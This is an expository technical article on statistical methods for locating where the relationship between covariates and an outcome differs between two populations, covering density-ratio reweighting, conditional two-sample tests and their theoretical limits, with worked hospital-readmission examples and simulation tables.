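# Finding where the relationship between covariates and outcome changes between two populations

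## What does it mean for a relationship to change in one region and not in another?

A predictive model estimates an outcome from recorded inputs, using a relationship learned from past records. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, and banks use them to predict which borrowers will default. A model is often applied to a different population from the one it learned from, for instance at another hospital, in another state or in a later year, and its predictions tend to get worse. One possible reason is that the outcome depends on the inputs differently in the new population. This change may affect only some people, such as elderly patients with many emergency visits. Methods from statistics and machine learning try to find the people for whom the relationship changed and to describe them in a few words.

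Some notation first. The source is the population behind the training records, and P is its probability distribution. The target is the population that receives the predictions, with distribution Q. The recorded inputs are the covariates, X, and the quantity to predict is the outcome, Y. A joint distribution factors into two parts,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

which are how often each covariate value occurs and how the outcome behaves at that value. Under covariate shift only the first part differs, so P(X) ≠ Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). Alvarez, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees*, have to assume this, because they work with target populations for which nobody has recorded outcomes yet. An outcome-conditional shift is a change in the second part, P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). Other names for it are concept drift, concept shift, outcome shift and Y|X-shift.

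Most real moves from one population to another change both the covariates and how the outcome depends on them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the move into two steps. The first replaces the source's covariates with the target's and keeps the outcome's dependence on them fixed, and the second replaces that dependence with the target's. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares this kind of split to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to break down disparities between groups in a similar way.

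To talk about *where* the relationship changed, one needs a quantity for each covariate value. The usual choice is the local difference,

d(x) = E_Q[Y | X = x] − E_P[Y | X = x],

the average outcome at x in the target minus the average outcome at x in the source. For a yes/no outcome this is a difference in risk. A region is a set of covariate values on which d(x), or some distance between the two whole distributions, is large. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, who found outcome-conditional shifts to be the dominant kind in tabular data such as census records, fit one model to each population and look for the values where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold b.

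A region must contain a positive share of people. If a covariate is continuous, like blood pressure, any single value has probability zero, so the conditional distribution of the outcome at that value can be defined arbitrarily. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, avoid this problem by assuming that the relationship varies smoothly with the covariate, so the distributions at neighboring values determine the distribution at that value.

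### Two hospitals

Suppose we compare patients over 65 at two hospitals, the source and the target. The outcome is readmission after discharge, and the only other covariate is whether the patient had few or many emergency visits in the past year. At both hospitals, the risk of readmission is 0.10 for patients with few visits and 0.30 for patients with many. But 20% of the source hospital's patients had many visits, compared with 60% of the target's.

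| Patients over 65 | Share at source | Risk at source | Share at target | Risk at target, no change | Risk at target, real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few visits | 80% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Many visits | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The relationship did not change for patients over 65. Every patient at the target has the same risk as a patient with the same record at the source, so d(x) is zero throughout. An analyst who compares the pooled rates, 0.14 and 0.22, might well report a change by mistake.

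Now let the risk for patients with many visits rise to 0.40 at the target. This is a real local change, with d(x) = 0.10 for patients over 65 with many visits and zero for the rest. The pooled gap grows to 14 points, but the pooled figures alone cannot separate the part that comes from the change in risk from the part that comes from the mix. For any region R, the gap splits as

E_Q[Y | R] − E_P[Y | R] = Σ Q(x | R) · d(x) + Σ [Q(x | R) − P(x | R)] · E_P[Y | x],

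where both sums run over the covariate values in R. The first sum is the local difference, averaged over the target's patients in the region. The second has nothing to do with any change in the relationship; it comes from the covariate mix inside the region. In the hospital example the first sum is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the second is 0.08.

### How far a pooled comparison can mislead

The second sum can be very large. In an appendix, Alvarez and colleagues give an example with two yes/no covariates, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the two agree. At the source the covariates are independent fair coin flips, and at the target they always agree. The rule that produces the outcome is the same in both places. But suppose a decision tree, which sorts records by a sequence of yes/no conditions, splits only on X₁. Along the path X₁ = 0, the outcome rate is 0.5 at the source and 1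 at the target, without any outcome-conditional shift. This matters for the whole subject because a path through a tree is also the most common form of readable rule.

The same thing happens with a trained model, which is a function that cannot change. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) took a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a breast tumor is malignant, and compared cases from January 1989 with later ones. It grouped the cases by the leaves of one tree at a time and measured how much of the shift in the forest's average prediction came from averages moving *within* leaves. The share was 0.4% with the best tree and 31.2% with the worst. Since the forest was fixed, all of that movement came from changes in the mix of cases inside the leaves. How far a group's average moves without any change in the function therefore depends on how the groups are cut. It moves little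 when the groups are split on the covariates whose mix changed.

A change in the mix of people in a region can also hide a change in the relationship, or reverse its apparent sign. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares mortgages from 2006 and 2010 in the records of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company. Among borrowers with a credit score below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Lenders had tightened their standards after the 2008 crisis, and the low-score borrowers who still got a loan in 2010 had better records in other respects. A model fitted to the 2006 loans predicts that only 2.4% of the 2010 group would default. On that estimate, the change of mix lowered the rate by about four points and a worse economy raised it by a little under 0.4 points, so the overall rate fell even though the risk for comparable borrowers rose. The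 estimated rise is small and relies on the 2006 model being accurate for a much more select group of borrowers, so its direction is more believable than its size.

One remedy is to compare only people who match on every covariate. This works in the hospital example, which has only two cells, but it soon fails as covariates are added. Lesnik and Schäfer note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes held fixed, while the number of cases in each cell shrinks. Most methods in this field borrow information across similar records so that they don't need exact matches.

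### A change relative to what was recorded

Suppose neither hospital had recorded emergency visits. Age would then be the only covariate, and the eight-point gap would be an outcome-conditional shift, because patients of the same age would have a higher risk at the target hospital. Whether a relationship "changed" therefore depends on which covariates are in the data.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately produced such a shift by leaving education out of a model that predicts employment from census records. They trained the model on West Virginia data and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and their method attributed a substantial part of the loss to an outcome-conditional shift. When they added education and retrained the model, again using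 only West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing covariates explain why these shifts are so common in tabular data. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

A covariate can also be present in both populations but mean different things. Singh and colleagues studied a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital (one that treats patients whatever their ability to pay), where its accuracy dropped by 6.1%. Their procedure flagged the number of emergency department encounters as the top explanation for both kinds of shift. They then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for whether covariate shift harmed any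 subgroup was no longer significant. A region that a method finds is therefore a starting point for investigation, which may reveal a data problem.

### Where a comparison is possible at all

We can compare the two relationships only at covariate values that occur in both populations, which make up the common support. In the example of Alvarez and colleagues, the combination X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 never occurs in the target population, so their statement that the outcome behaves the same way for this combination is a stipulation that no target data could contradict.

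Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, assume that both populations have the same support, as do Moskvichev and colleagues. Cai and colleagues instead construct an artificial population in the region where the two overlap. Their construction and one of the two testing frameworks that Lee and colleagues propose require the density ratio q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of X at the source and the target. This ratio measures how much more often a covariate value occurs in the target than in the source. For patients over 65, it is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for those with many visits and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for those with few. If one weights each source patient by this ratio, the false gap disappears, because the source's pooled rate becomes 0.22, which is the target's rate when no risk has changed.

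With dozens of covariates one cannot read the ratio off a table. The standard trick is to pool the records and train a domain classifier, a model that predicts from the covariates alone which population a record came from. Write π(x) for its estimate of the probability that a record with covariates x is from the target, and n_P and n_Q for the numbers of source and target records. Then

q(x)/p(x) = (n_P / n_Q) · π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

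*Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) traces this equivalence to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke. In causal inference, π(x) corresponds to the propensity score, the probability that a person with given covariates receives a treatment.

Density ratios have a practical weakness. Where source records are rare, p(x) is close to zero and the ratio blows up, so a handful of records can dominate an estimate. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns of exactly this when the overlap is limited, and adds that the method is sensitive to whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Cai and colleagues avoid the blow-up by moving both populations to a shared distribution,

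s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only where both densities are. A source record then gets a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which cannot exceed 1, and a target record a weight proportional to p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Up to a constant, the source weight is a case of the "relative density ratio" that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) recommends because it stays bounded when the plain ratio does not.

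Here is one weight worked out. Say the source supplies 4,000 patients over 65 and the target 1,000. Among those with many visits there are 800 source patients and 600 target patients, so a good domain classifier gives π = 600/1,400 ≈ 0.43. This number is too low to use as it stands, because the target supplied fewer records overall. With α for the target's share of the pooled records, here 0.2, the corrected weight for a source record is

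π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] ≈ 0.43 / (0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.94.

For few visits, the same formula gives about 0.42. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and it is 2.25, which matches the ratio from the true densities (0.75 to 0.33). Without the correction, it would have been nearly 3.9. After weighting, 36% of the shared population has many visits, between the source's 20% and the target's 60%. Defining the shared distribution by the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would instead give 33%, and Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on the choice of definition.

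The *average* size of a change does depend on the mix of patients, though. In the version where risk really rises, d(x) is ten points for patients with many visits, regardless of the mix. But the average change over all patients over 65 is 2 points with the source's mix, 3.6 with the shared mix and 6 with the target's. This is one reason to prefer a map of d(x) to a single summary number.

### Errors of a test

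All of these quantities are estimated from samples, so some apparent differences are noise. A test makes a type I error when it declares a difference that does not exist, and its power is the chance that it detects a difference that does. Lee and colleagues follow the usual convention of requiring the chance of a type I error to stay below a chosen level, often 5%, for every pair of populations whose conditional distributions agree, and then seeking the most powerful test that meets this requirement.

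A test for local change can make a type I error or miss a change at each covariate value. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, call the set of values at which a test declares a difference the covariate rejection region. A type I error is a value inside this region where nothing changed, and a miss is a value outside it where something did. They also point out that a test should never reject where there are no data, so it will certainly miss any change there unless one assumes something about how the relationship carries over from other values.

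With samples of 4,000 and 1,000 patients from the two populations, a standard 5% test for two proportions has about 97% power to detect the change in risk from 0.30 to 0.40 among patients with many visits. With a tenth as many patients, the power is about 23%. If the same test is applied to the pooled rates when *no* risk has changed, it rejects almost every time. Rejecting is correct if the question is whether the pooled rates differ, but as a test of whether the relationship changed, it has a type I error rate close to 100%, and collecting more patients makes a false rejection even more likely.

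### Distribution, mean or error

So far "the relationship" has meant average risk, but methods look for different things, and they can disagree about where a change is.

In the broadest sense, the relationship changes at x if the outcome's distribution there differs between the two populations. A narrower definition counts only a change in the outcome's mean, which d(x) measures. The two definitions are equivalent for a yes/no outcome, because the risk determines the whole distribution. But length of stay can have the same mean in both populations and still differ in distribution. For example, patients at x might average five days at both hospitals, with nearly everyone staying four to six days at one and a mix of very short and very long stays at the other.

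A test that is sensitive to any change in the outcome's distribution can be worse at detecting changes in the mean. Massiani and colleagues simulated two data sets with the same mean at every covariate value but differently shaped noise, one with a single peak and one with two. A version of their test that is sensitive to the whole distribution detected the difference with confidence, while a version that compares only means rejected no more often than chance. They then gave both data sets the same noise and different means, and the versions sensitive to the whole distribution missed more of the differences than the version that compares means. An analyst who cares only about average risk is therefore better off using a test that compares means.

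The third possible object is the error of a particular model. Singh and colleagues compare a fixed model's expected loss at x in the two populations, since a hospital that already runs a model mostly wants to know where that model has become unreliable. This loss gap is related to d(x) but differs from it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk of 0.30 for patients with many visits. If their risk rises to 0.40, the model's expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.25. If their risk instead falls to 0.20, the relationship has changed by the same amount, but the error falls to 0.17.

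Average error is even less informative. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, found no significant drop in performance over time and took this as a sign that the relationship was stable, but acknowledged that steady performance alone does not rule out a change. In the hospital example, suppose risk at the target rises from 0.30 to 0.40 for patients with many visits and falls from 0.10 to 0.025 for those with few. A model that still predicts 0.30 and 0.10 has an average squared error of 0.162 at the target, the same as if neither risk had changed.

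## Can one test whether the relationship changed anywhere at all?

Before searching for the region where a relationship changed, an analyst may want to know whether it changed anywhere. A conditional two-sample test addresses this question. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: P(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X = x) for almost every x,

and its alternative is that the two distributions differ on a set of covariate values with positive probability.

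If one pools the records and gives each a label Z for the population it came from, H₀ holds exactly when Y is independent of Z given X. In the hospital example, this means that once one knows a patient's covariates, knowing the hospital doesn't help to predict readmission. The many existing tests of conditional independence are therefore relevant here.

When the covariates take only a few values, testing H₀ is easy. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the standard method, the local permutation test. The test groups the records by covariate value, shuffles the labels within each group many times, and checks how often shuffling produces a difference as large as the real one. If H₀ holds, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement, so the test has the correct type I error with any measure of difference.

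The earlier example had 800 source and 600 target patients with many emergency visits. If their risk rises from 0.30 in the source to 0.40 in the target, the expected gap is 10 percentage points. Shuffling the labels within this group gives gaps with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the test will usually reject. The labels must be shuffled within the group because shuffling them across all patients over 65 would only test the pooled rates, which differ even when no risk has changed.

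### Why no test works without assumptions

With a continuous covariate such as exact blood pressure, no two patients share a value, so each group contains one record and shuffling within groups changes nothing. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can avoid this problem. Suppose that the data have densities and that a test has a type I error of at most α for *every* pair of populations that satisfies H₀. Then its power is at most α against every pair that violates H₀. With α = 5%, the test is no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for any sample sizes, even if every variable has a limited range.

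The easiest way to see why is through a related theorem about tests of conditional independence, which Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. Suppose we have a list of a million records from two hospitals where the relationship really differs, and no covariate value appears twice. If we treat this list as the population, each covariate value has exactly one outcome. Once we know the covariates, the hospital adds no information about the outcome, so the null hypothesis holds. But 100 random draws from the list look just like 100 fresh records from the real hospitals unless some record is drawn twice, which happens about 0.5% of the time. A test that often rejects for the real hospitals therefore often rejects for the list too, which a valid test may not do because the null hypothesis holds for the list.

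Their bound on the power makes this precise:

power ≤ α·ρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

Here n is the number of records, J is the length of the imaginary list (any whole number that is at least n(n − 1)), and ρ is the probability that J records all have different covariate values. The bound depends on how often covariate values repeat and covers discrete covariates as well as continuous ones. For instance, with 100 records, a list of a million, and 47 independent yes/no covariates that each split the population evenly, the power of a 5% test is at most about 6%. Real covariates are correlated, so their values repeat more often than in this example, but a hospital table with dozens of columns is probably closer to it than to the example with two cells.

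The continuous case needs a different construction, because a list is not a population with a density. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) provides one by hiding one variable in the far digits of another. Here, that means writing each patient's blood pressure in binary and setting some very distant digit to 1 if the patient was readmitted and to 0 otherwise. The change to each blood pressure is too small to notice, yet blood pressure now determines readmission by the same rule at both hospitals, so H₀ holds. A test could look for a code in one particular digit, but there are a great many possible codes, and Shah and Peters show that for any given test, at least one code goes undetected.

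Shah and Peters also prove that some alternatives differ from every null distribution by at least 1/24 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A valid test has no power even against these alternatives, because it has to guard against all the codes at once, and a mixture of many coded populations can be arbitrarily close to the real one.

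Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply directly to two samples, because it assumes that records arrive independently with their labels. The number from each population is then random, whereas in a two-sample problem it is fixed at n₁ for the source and n₂ for the target. Lee and colleagues address this by turning any two-sample test into a test of conditional independence. They draw a large number N of randomly labeled records. If these include at least n₁ from the source and n₂ from the target, they run the two-sample test on the first n₁ and n₂ of them, and otherwise they accept H₀. The new test is valid whenever the original is, so by the theorem its power is at most α. The chance of having too few records from either population approaches zero as N grows, so the original test's power cannot exceed α either.

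Shuffling all the labels is still always valid for comparing two whole distributions without conditioning. Conditional testing can still work in practice too, because nobody believes that a distant decimal digit of blood pressure encodes readmission. But the analyst has to rule out such populations by assumption, and the test's reliability depends on that assumption.

### Smoothness and bins

A natural assumption is that patients with nearly the same covariates have nearly the same distribution of outcomes. One can then cut the covariates into bins and shuffle labels within each bin. Under suitable smoothness conditions, Kim and colleagues show that the type I error exceeds α by at most a constant times

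√n · (L·h)^γ,

where h is the width of the widest bin, L limits how fast the distributions change with the covariates, and γ, between 1 and 2, depends on the type of smoothness.

With fixed bins, such as "patients over 65", a larger sample makes a false rejection more likely, as with the pooled rates. Even in the best case, γ = 2, the bins must narrow faster than n^(−1/4), so with 16 times as many records they have to be less than half as wide. For ten covariates that means over 1,000 times as many bins, with far fewer records in each. Kim and colleagues prove that their conditions cannot be relaxed much, because with bins that are too wide, some tests of this kind have a type I error close to 1. They recover part of the lost power by shuffling within fine bins while measuring the difference within coarser ones.

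### Borrowing a test of conditional independence

The pooled records almost meet the requirements of existing conditional independence tests, except that the source and target sample sizes are fixed. Lee and colleagues solve this by discarding a few records. With 4,000 source and 1,000 target records, the procedure works as follows.

1. Choose a total a little below 5,000. With the setting from their simulations, their formula gives 4,724.
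2. Draw the number of source records from a binomial distribution with 4,724 trials and probability 0.8. This gives about 3,779, with a standard deviation of 27. The remainder, about 945, will come from the target.
3. If the draw calls for more records than one of the samples has, accept H₀. Here the chance of that is about 2%.
4. Otherwise take the required numbers of records, merge and shuffle them, and run the test of conditional independence.

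In large samples, the resulting test has the same type I error and power as the original test. Some tests work without the subsampling, but Lee and colleagues give an example of a simple statistic whose variance is different when the sample sizes are fixed, so skipping the subsampling can produce the wrong type I error.

One popular choice for the last step is the generalized covariance measure of Shah and Peters. It uses two regressions, one that predicts the outcome from the covariates and one that predicts the population label from the covariates. (The latter is a domain classifier.) Each record then has two residuals. Multiply them to get R, and compute

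T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).

Under H₀ the residuals are uncorrelated and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test assumes that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, instead of making an assumption about the whole distribution. Neither regression has to be very accurate, because their errors are multiplied together.

However, the measure can miss some changes completely. Because the label has only two values, mean(R) estimates the average of π(x)·(1 − π(x))·d(x) over the pooled records, where π(x) is the probability that a record with covariates x is from the target. For samples of equal size, this is proportional to the average of d(x) under the shared distribution that Cai and colleagues use. Increases and decreases can therefore cancel. In the hospital example, 36% of the shared population had many visits. If the risk rises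 from 0.30 to 0.40 for them and falls from 0.10 to about 0.044 for everyone else, the average is zero, and the test will not detect the change however many patients there are.

### Reweighting one population to match the other

A different approach starts from the joint distributions of covariates and outcome. If H₀ holds, then

Q(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · P(x, y),

so the source records, weighted by the density ratio, have the same joint distribution as the target records. This turns the problem into an ordinary two-sample comparison, which Lee and colleagues carry out in several ways.

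Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, rank each target record among the source records by the score P(y | x)/Q(y | x), which measures how much more typical a record's outcome is of the source than of the target. Suppose again that the risk for patients with many visits rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Among them, the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for the readmitted and 0.70/0.60 ≈ 1.17 for the rest. A target record's rank is the weighted share of source records with a lower score, with ties broken at random. Under H₀ this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the relationship changed, it averages less than one half. The true scores are unknown, but the method can estimate them with almost any classification algorithm.

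Another option is to train a classifier to tell the two populations apart using both covariates and outcome, with the weights applied. Under H₀ every classifier has an accuracy of 50%. Otherwise the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the target and the reweighted source. A local change may raise this accuracy only slightly. In the hospital example, 60% of the target's patients have a risk that rose by 10 points, so TV is 0.06 and the best possible classifier is right only 53% of the time. If the same rise affected 2% of patients, it would be right 50.1% of the time.

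The third comparison uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. The squared distance between the populations is the average similarity within one, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. Source records are weighted in every average that includes them. For suitable kernels, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

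All of these tests depend on the estimated density ratio. If the estimate is wrong, the reweighted source won't match the target even when the relationship is unchanged, and the test may indicate a change when only the weights are wrong. To limit this, Lee and colleagues estimate the ratio on separate records. In their simulations, they set aside 80% of the records available for testing to do this, knowing that it may reduce the test's power.

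### Comparing outcomes at similar covariate values

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, avoid the density ratio. They use the conditional energy distance, whose square at x is

2·E|Y_P − Y_Q| − E|Y_P − Y_P′| − E|Y_Q − Y_Q′|.

All outcomes belong to people with covariates x, and a prime marks a second person from the same population. For a yes/no outcome, the expression simplifies to 2·d(x)², so increases at some covariate values cannot cancel decreases at others. The test statistic sums this squared distance over all covariate values, giving more weight to values that are common in both populations. Since no two records have exactly the same covariates, the test estimates each term from records with similar ones.

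Yan and Zhang use a local bootstrap to find out how large the statistic gets under H₀. They keep each record's covariates and draw a new outcome for it from the pooled records of both populations, favoring close neighbors. This creates data in which the relationship is nearly the same in both populations. However, averaging over neighbors introduces a bias that is no longer negligible with four or more covariates. The number of operations needed to compute the statistic also grows with the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by 16.

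Some recent tests replace neighbors with generative models. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) trains models to produce artificial outcomes for given covariates and compares these outcomes. It reports accurate type I errors and competitive power, particularly with many covariates. It requires only that the models converge to the true distributions, however slowly. By the hardness theorem, though, no single sample size is large enough for every null distribution. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) takes a similar approach but still describes the problem as challenging with many covariates and several outcomes.

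### Reassigning the population labels

The type I error can be controlled exactly with continuous covariates and a finite sample when the analyst knows the propensity π(x) without estimating it. Moskvichev and colleagues keep the covariates and outcomes fixed and redraw the labels according to the propensity, holding the two sample sizes fixed. They recompute the statistic for each redraw and reject H₀ if the value from the real labels is unusually large compared with the redrawn values. Under H₀ the labels depend on the covariates alone, so the redrawn labels are as plausible as the real ones. The type I error control therefore holds for every statistic they consider, even a badly biased one.

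Knowing the propensity rules out the hidden codes from the hardness theorem. If a distant digit of blood pressure encoded readmission, and readmission was more common at the target, then patients with a 1 in that digit would be more likely to come from the target. The propensity would jump when the digit changed, and an analyst who knows the propensity can see that it doesn't. Analysts usually know the propensity only when they assigned the records themselves, as in a randomized experiment. For two hospitals they have to estimate it, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

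Moskvichev and colleagues also studied how much weight a test should give to common covariate values. Their kernel statistics have a smoothing level s. At s = 0, how often a covariate value occurs doesn't affect the statistic, and at higher levels differences count more where data are plentiful. They simulated 100 records from each population, with a single covariate concentrated around 0.5. When the two relationships agreed near 0.5 and diverged toward the edges, tests with s = 0 or 0.5 had the most power. When the relationships differed in the middle as well, s = 0 was the worst choice, and power rose until s reached 1.5. So the best level depends on where the change is, which the analyst doesn't know yet. They suggest using part of the data to choose the level, which reduces power somewhat but lowers the risk of a very poor choice.

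### How the tests perform

Lee and colleagues compared twelve tests on simulated data with 10 covariates, using 500 repetitions and a level of 0.05. The covariates are independent and normal, and four of their means differ by one standard deviation between the populations, which makes the density ratio unbounded. A second version truncates every covariate at −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the ratio below 9. In the first scenario, the outcome is linear in the covariates with heavy-tailed noise, and it shifts by 0.5 between the populations at every covariate value. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each of eight tests rejected H₀.

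| Test | Unbounded ratio: no change, n = 200 | Unbounded ratio: change, n = 2,000 | Bounded ratio: no change, n = 200 | Bounded ratio: change, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized covariance measure | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Weighted rank sum | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Approximate kernel test of conditional independence | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Conditional energy distance | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
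| Projected covariance measure | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Reweighted kernel distance, all pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Reweighted classifier accuracy | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Reweighted kernel distance, in blocks | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With an unbounded ratio, several of the reweighting tests reject barely more than 5% of the time, even at n = 2,000. This is because the average squared weight for these populations is e⁴ ≈ 55, so by a rough calculation 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. The weighted rank sum does much better than the other reweighting tests, though this scenario follows one from Hu and Lei's own work and may suit it. With a bounded ratio, ten of the twelve tests have power above 0.9. Some of that improvement is unrelated to the ratio, because cutting off the covariates also makes the outcome less variable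 and the regressions easier.

The false rejections at n = 200 are more worrying. The classifier test rejected 22% of the time when nothing had changed, instead of the intended 5%, and 500 repetitions are enough to rule out chance as the explanation. It needed 2,000 records to bring this rate down to 6%. With an unbounded ratio and 200 records, no test whose type I error was close to 5% had power above 14%.

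The ranking of the tests also depends on the kind of change. In the second scenario, the outcome in one population no longer depends on the tenth covariate and has much less noise. The difference in means is then proportional to the tenth covariate, which is symmetric around zero in both populations, so positive and negative differences cancel exactly and the generalized covariance measure loses power. A test based on variable importance did well here, though it had almost no power in the first scenario. Lee and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every scenario. A sensible precaution is to simulate data with one's own covariates and a plausible change before choosing a test.

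They also tried the reweighting tests on real covariates, from a data set of 21,263 superconductors with 81 features. They drew two samples with different covariate distributions and assigned outcomes so that H₀ was true. When they estimated the density ratio with a linear logistic regression, several tests rejected too often, especially those based on a classifier. A more flexible kernel logistic regression brought the error rates much closer to 5%. On a data set of diamonds with six covariates, most of the tests worked well with either estimator. When there are many covariates, a rejection by a reweighting test may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the density ratio, so it is worth checking whether the rejection persists with another estimator.

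### Changes that are too small to matter

Even a valid test of H₀ may not be useful, because two hospitals never have *exactly* the same relationship, and a good test will reject H₀ given enough data. For example, with about 33,000 many-visit patients from each hospital, a standard 5% test has 80% power to detect a rise in risk from 0.30 to 0.31.

Dette, Möllenhoff and Wied (2025), in *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions*, therefore test a different null hypothesis, that the distance between the two outcome distributions is at most some threshold Δ. They do this at one covariate value x, which the analyst fixes in advance. Hardly any records have exactly this value, so they need a model that lets them also use records with other values. They assume that the probability of an outcome of at most y is Λ(xᵀβ(y)), where Λ is a known function, such as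 the normal distribution function, and the coefficients β(y) can vary with y.

Their test rejects when

T̂ > Δ² + c·V̂.

Here T̂ is the estimated squared distance, and V̂ measures how much that estimate varies when one recomputes it on growing portions of the data, so the test needs no separate variance estimate or bootstrap. For a 5% test with the paper's usual settings, c is about 1.75. As the samples grow, the probability of rejection goes to 0 if the true distance is below Δ and to 1 if it is above. More data therefore makes the test less likely to reject because of a small change, whereas it makes a test of exact equality more likely to do so.

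The analyst still has to choose Δ. Dette and colleagues compare German incomes in 2013 and 2020, and set Δ to the distance the income distribution would have moved if incomes had risen exactly as much as consumer prices. A hospital could similarly base Δ on the change in risk that would alter a patient's care. The choice is harder when there is no such outside standard. The result also depends on the model being roughly right at the chosen x.

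This test at least concerns a known covariate value, whereas a rejection by one of the global tests means only that the relationships differ on *some* set of values with positive probability. Different changes can produce the same statistic. In the hospital example, the best classifier has an accuracy of 53% whether the rise is 10 points for the 60% of target patients with many visits or 15 points for the 40% with few visits. Telling these cases apart requires a hypothesis for each covariate value, which is how *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) sets up the problem.

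## How can a test say at which covariate values the relationship differs?

One way to locate a difference with a global test is to divide the covariate space into regions and test each one. But if an analyst picks the regions where a difference stands out in the data and then tests them on the same data, the test rejects too often, because noise influenced the choice. Fixing the regions in advance avoids this, but a region may then contain both values where the relationship differs and values where it doesn't.

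### A test at one chosen value

Yan, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing*, test the null hypothesis

P(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X = x)

at a single value x that the analyst chooses. For example, the question might be whether length of stay has the same distribution at both hospitals for 70-year-olds with three emergency visits. The test gives each record a weight that falls with its distance from x. Like Yan and Zhang's global test, it then compares outcomes using the conditional energy distance, or an equivalent kernel distance, and judges the result with a local bootstrap.

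The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall. A wide neighborhood contains more records, but their covariate values differ more from x. For example, suppose the risk of readmission at both hospitals is 20% at age 70 and rises by one percentage point per year of age, so the relationship is the same. Each hospital has 20 patients aged 70. For each additional year of age, the source has one patient fewer and the target has one more. To test at age 70, an analyst compares the readmission rates of all patients within h years of that age. The target's patients in this window are older on average, by about h²/30 years, which creates a false gap in readmission rates.

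| Ages compared | Patients per hospital | False gap | Rejections if nothing changed | Rejections if risk rose by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 to 71 | 40 | 0.03 points | 5% | 18% |
| 65 to 75 | 200 | 0.8 points | 5.5% | 71% |
| 55 to 85 | 600 | 7.5 points | 90% | nearly 100% |

With the narrow window, the test is valid but has little power. With the widest window, it usually detects a change that did not happen. The middle window works well here, but an analyst can't tell this from the data without knowing how risk depends on age.

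Yan and colleagues derive how fast the bandwidth h must shrink for the bias to become negligible in large samples. With n records, p covariates and an ordinary smoothing kernel, n·h^(p+2) has to approach zero. The number of records near x is proportional to n·h^p, so that number must grow more slowly than n^(2/(p+2)). Ignoring constants, a million records leave at most about 10,000 useful ones near x with one covariate, 100 with four and 10 with ten. A purely local test is therefore practical only with a few covariates.

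The test of Dette and colleagues also concerns one value of x, but it avoids this problem by fitting a regression model to all the records. It can detect a distance that exceeds the threshold Δ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. An analyst who can't justify a particular Δ can compute the smallest Δ at which the test does not reject, which is the square root of T̂ − c·V̂, or zero if T̂ − c·V̂ is negative.

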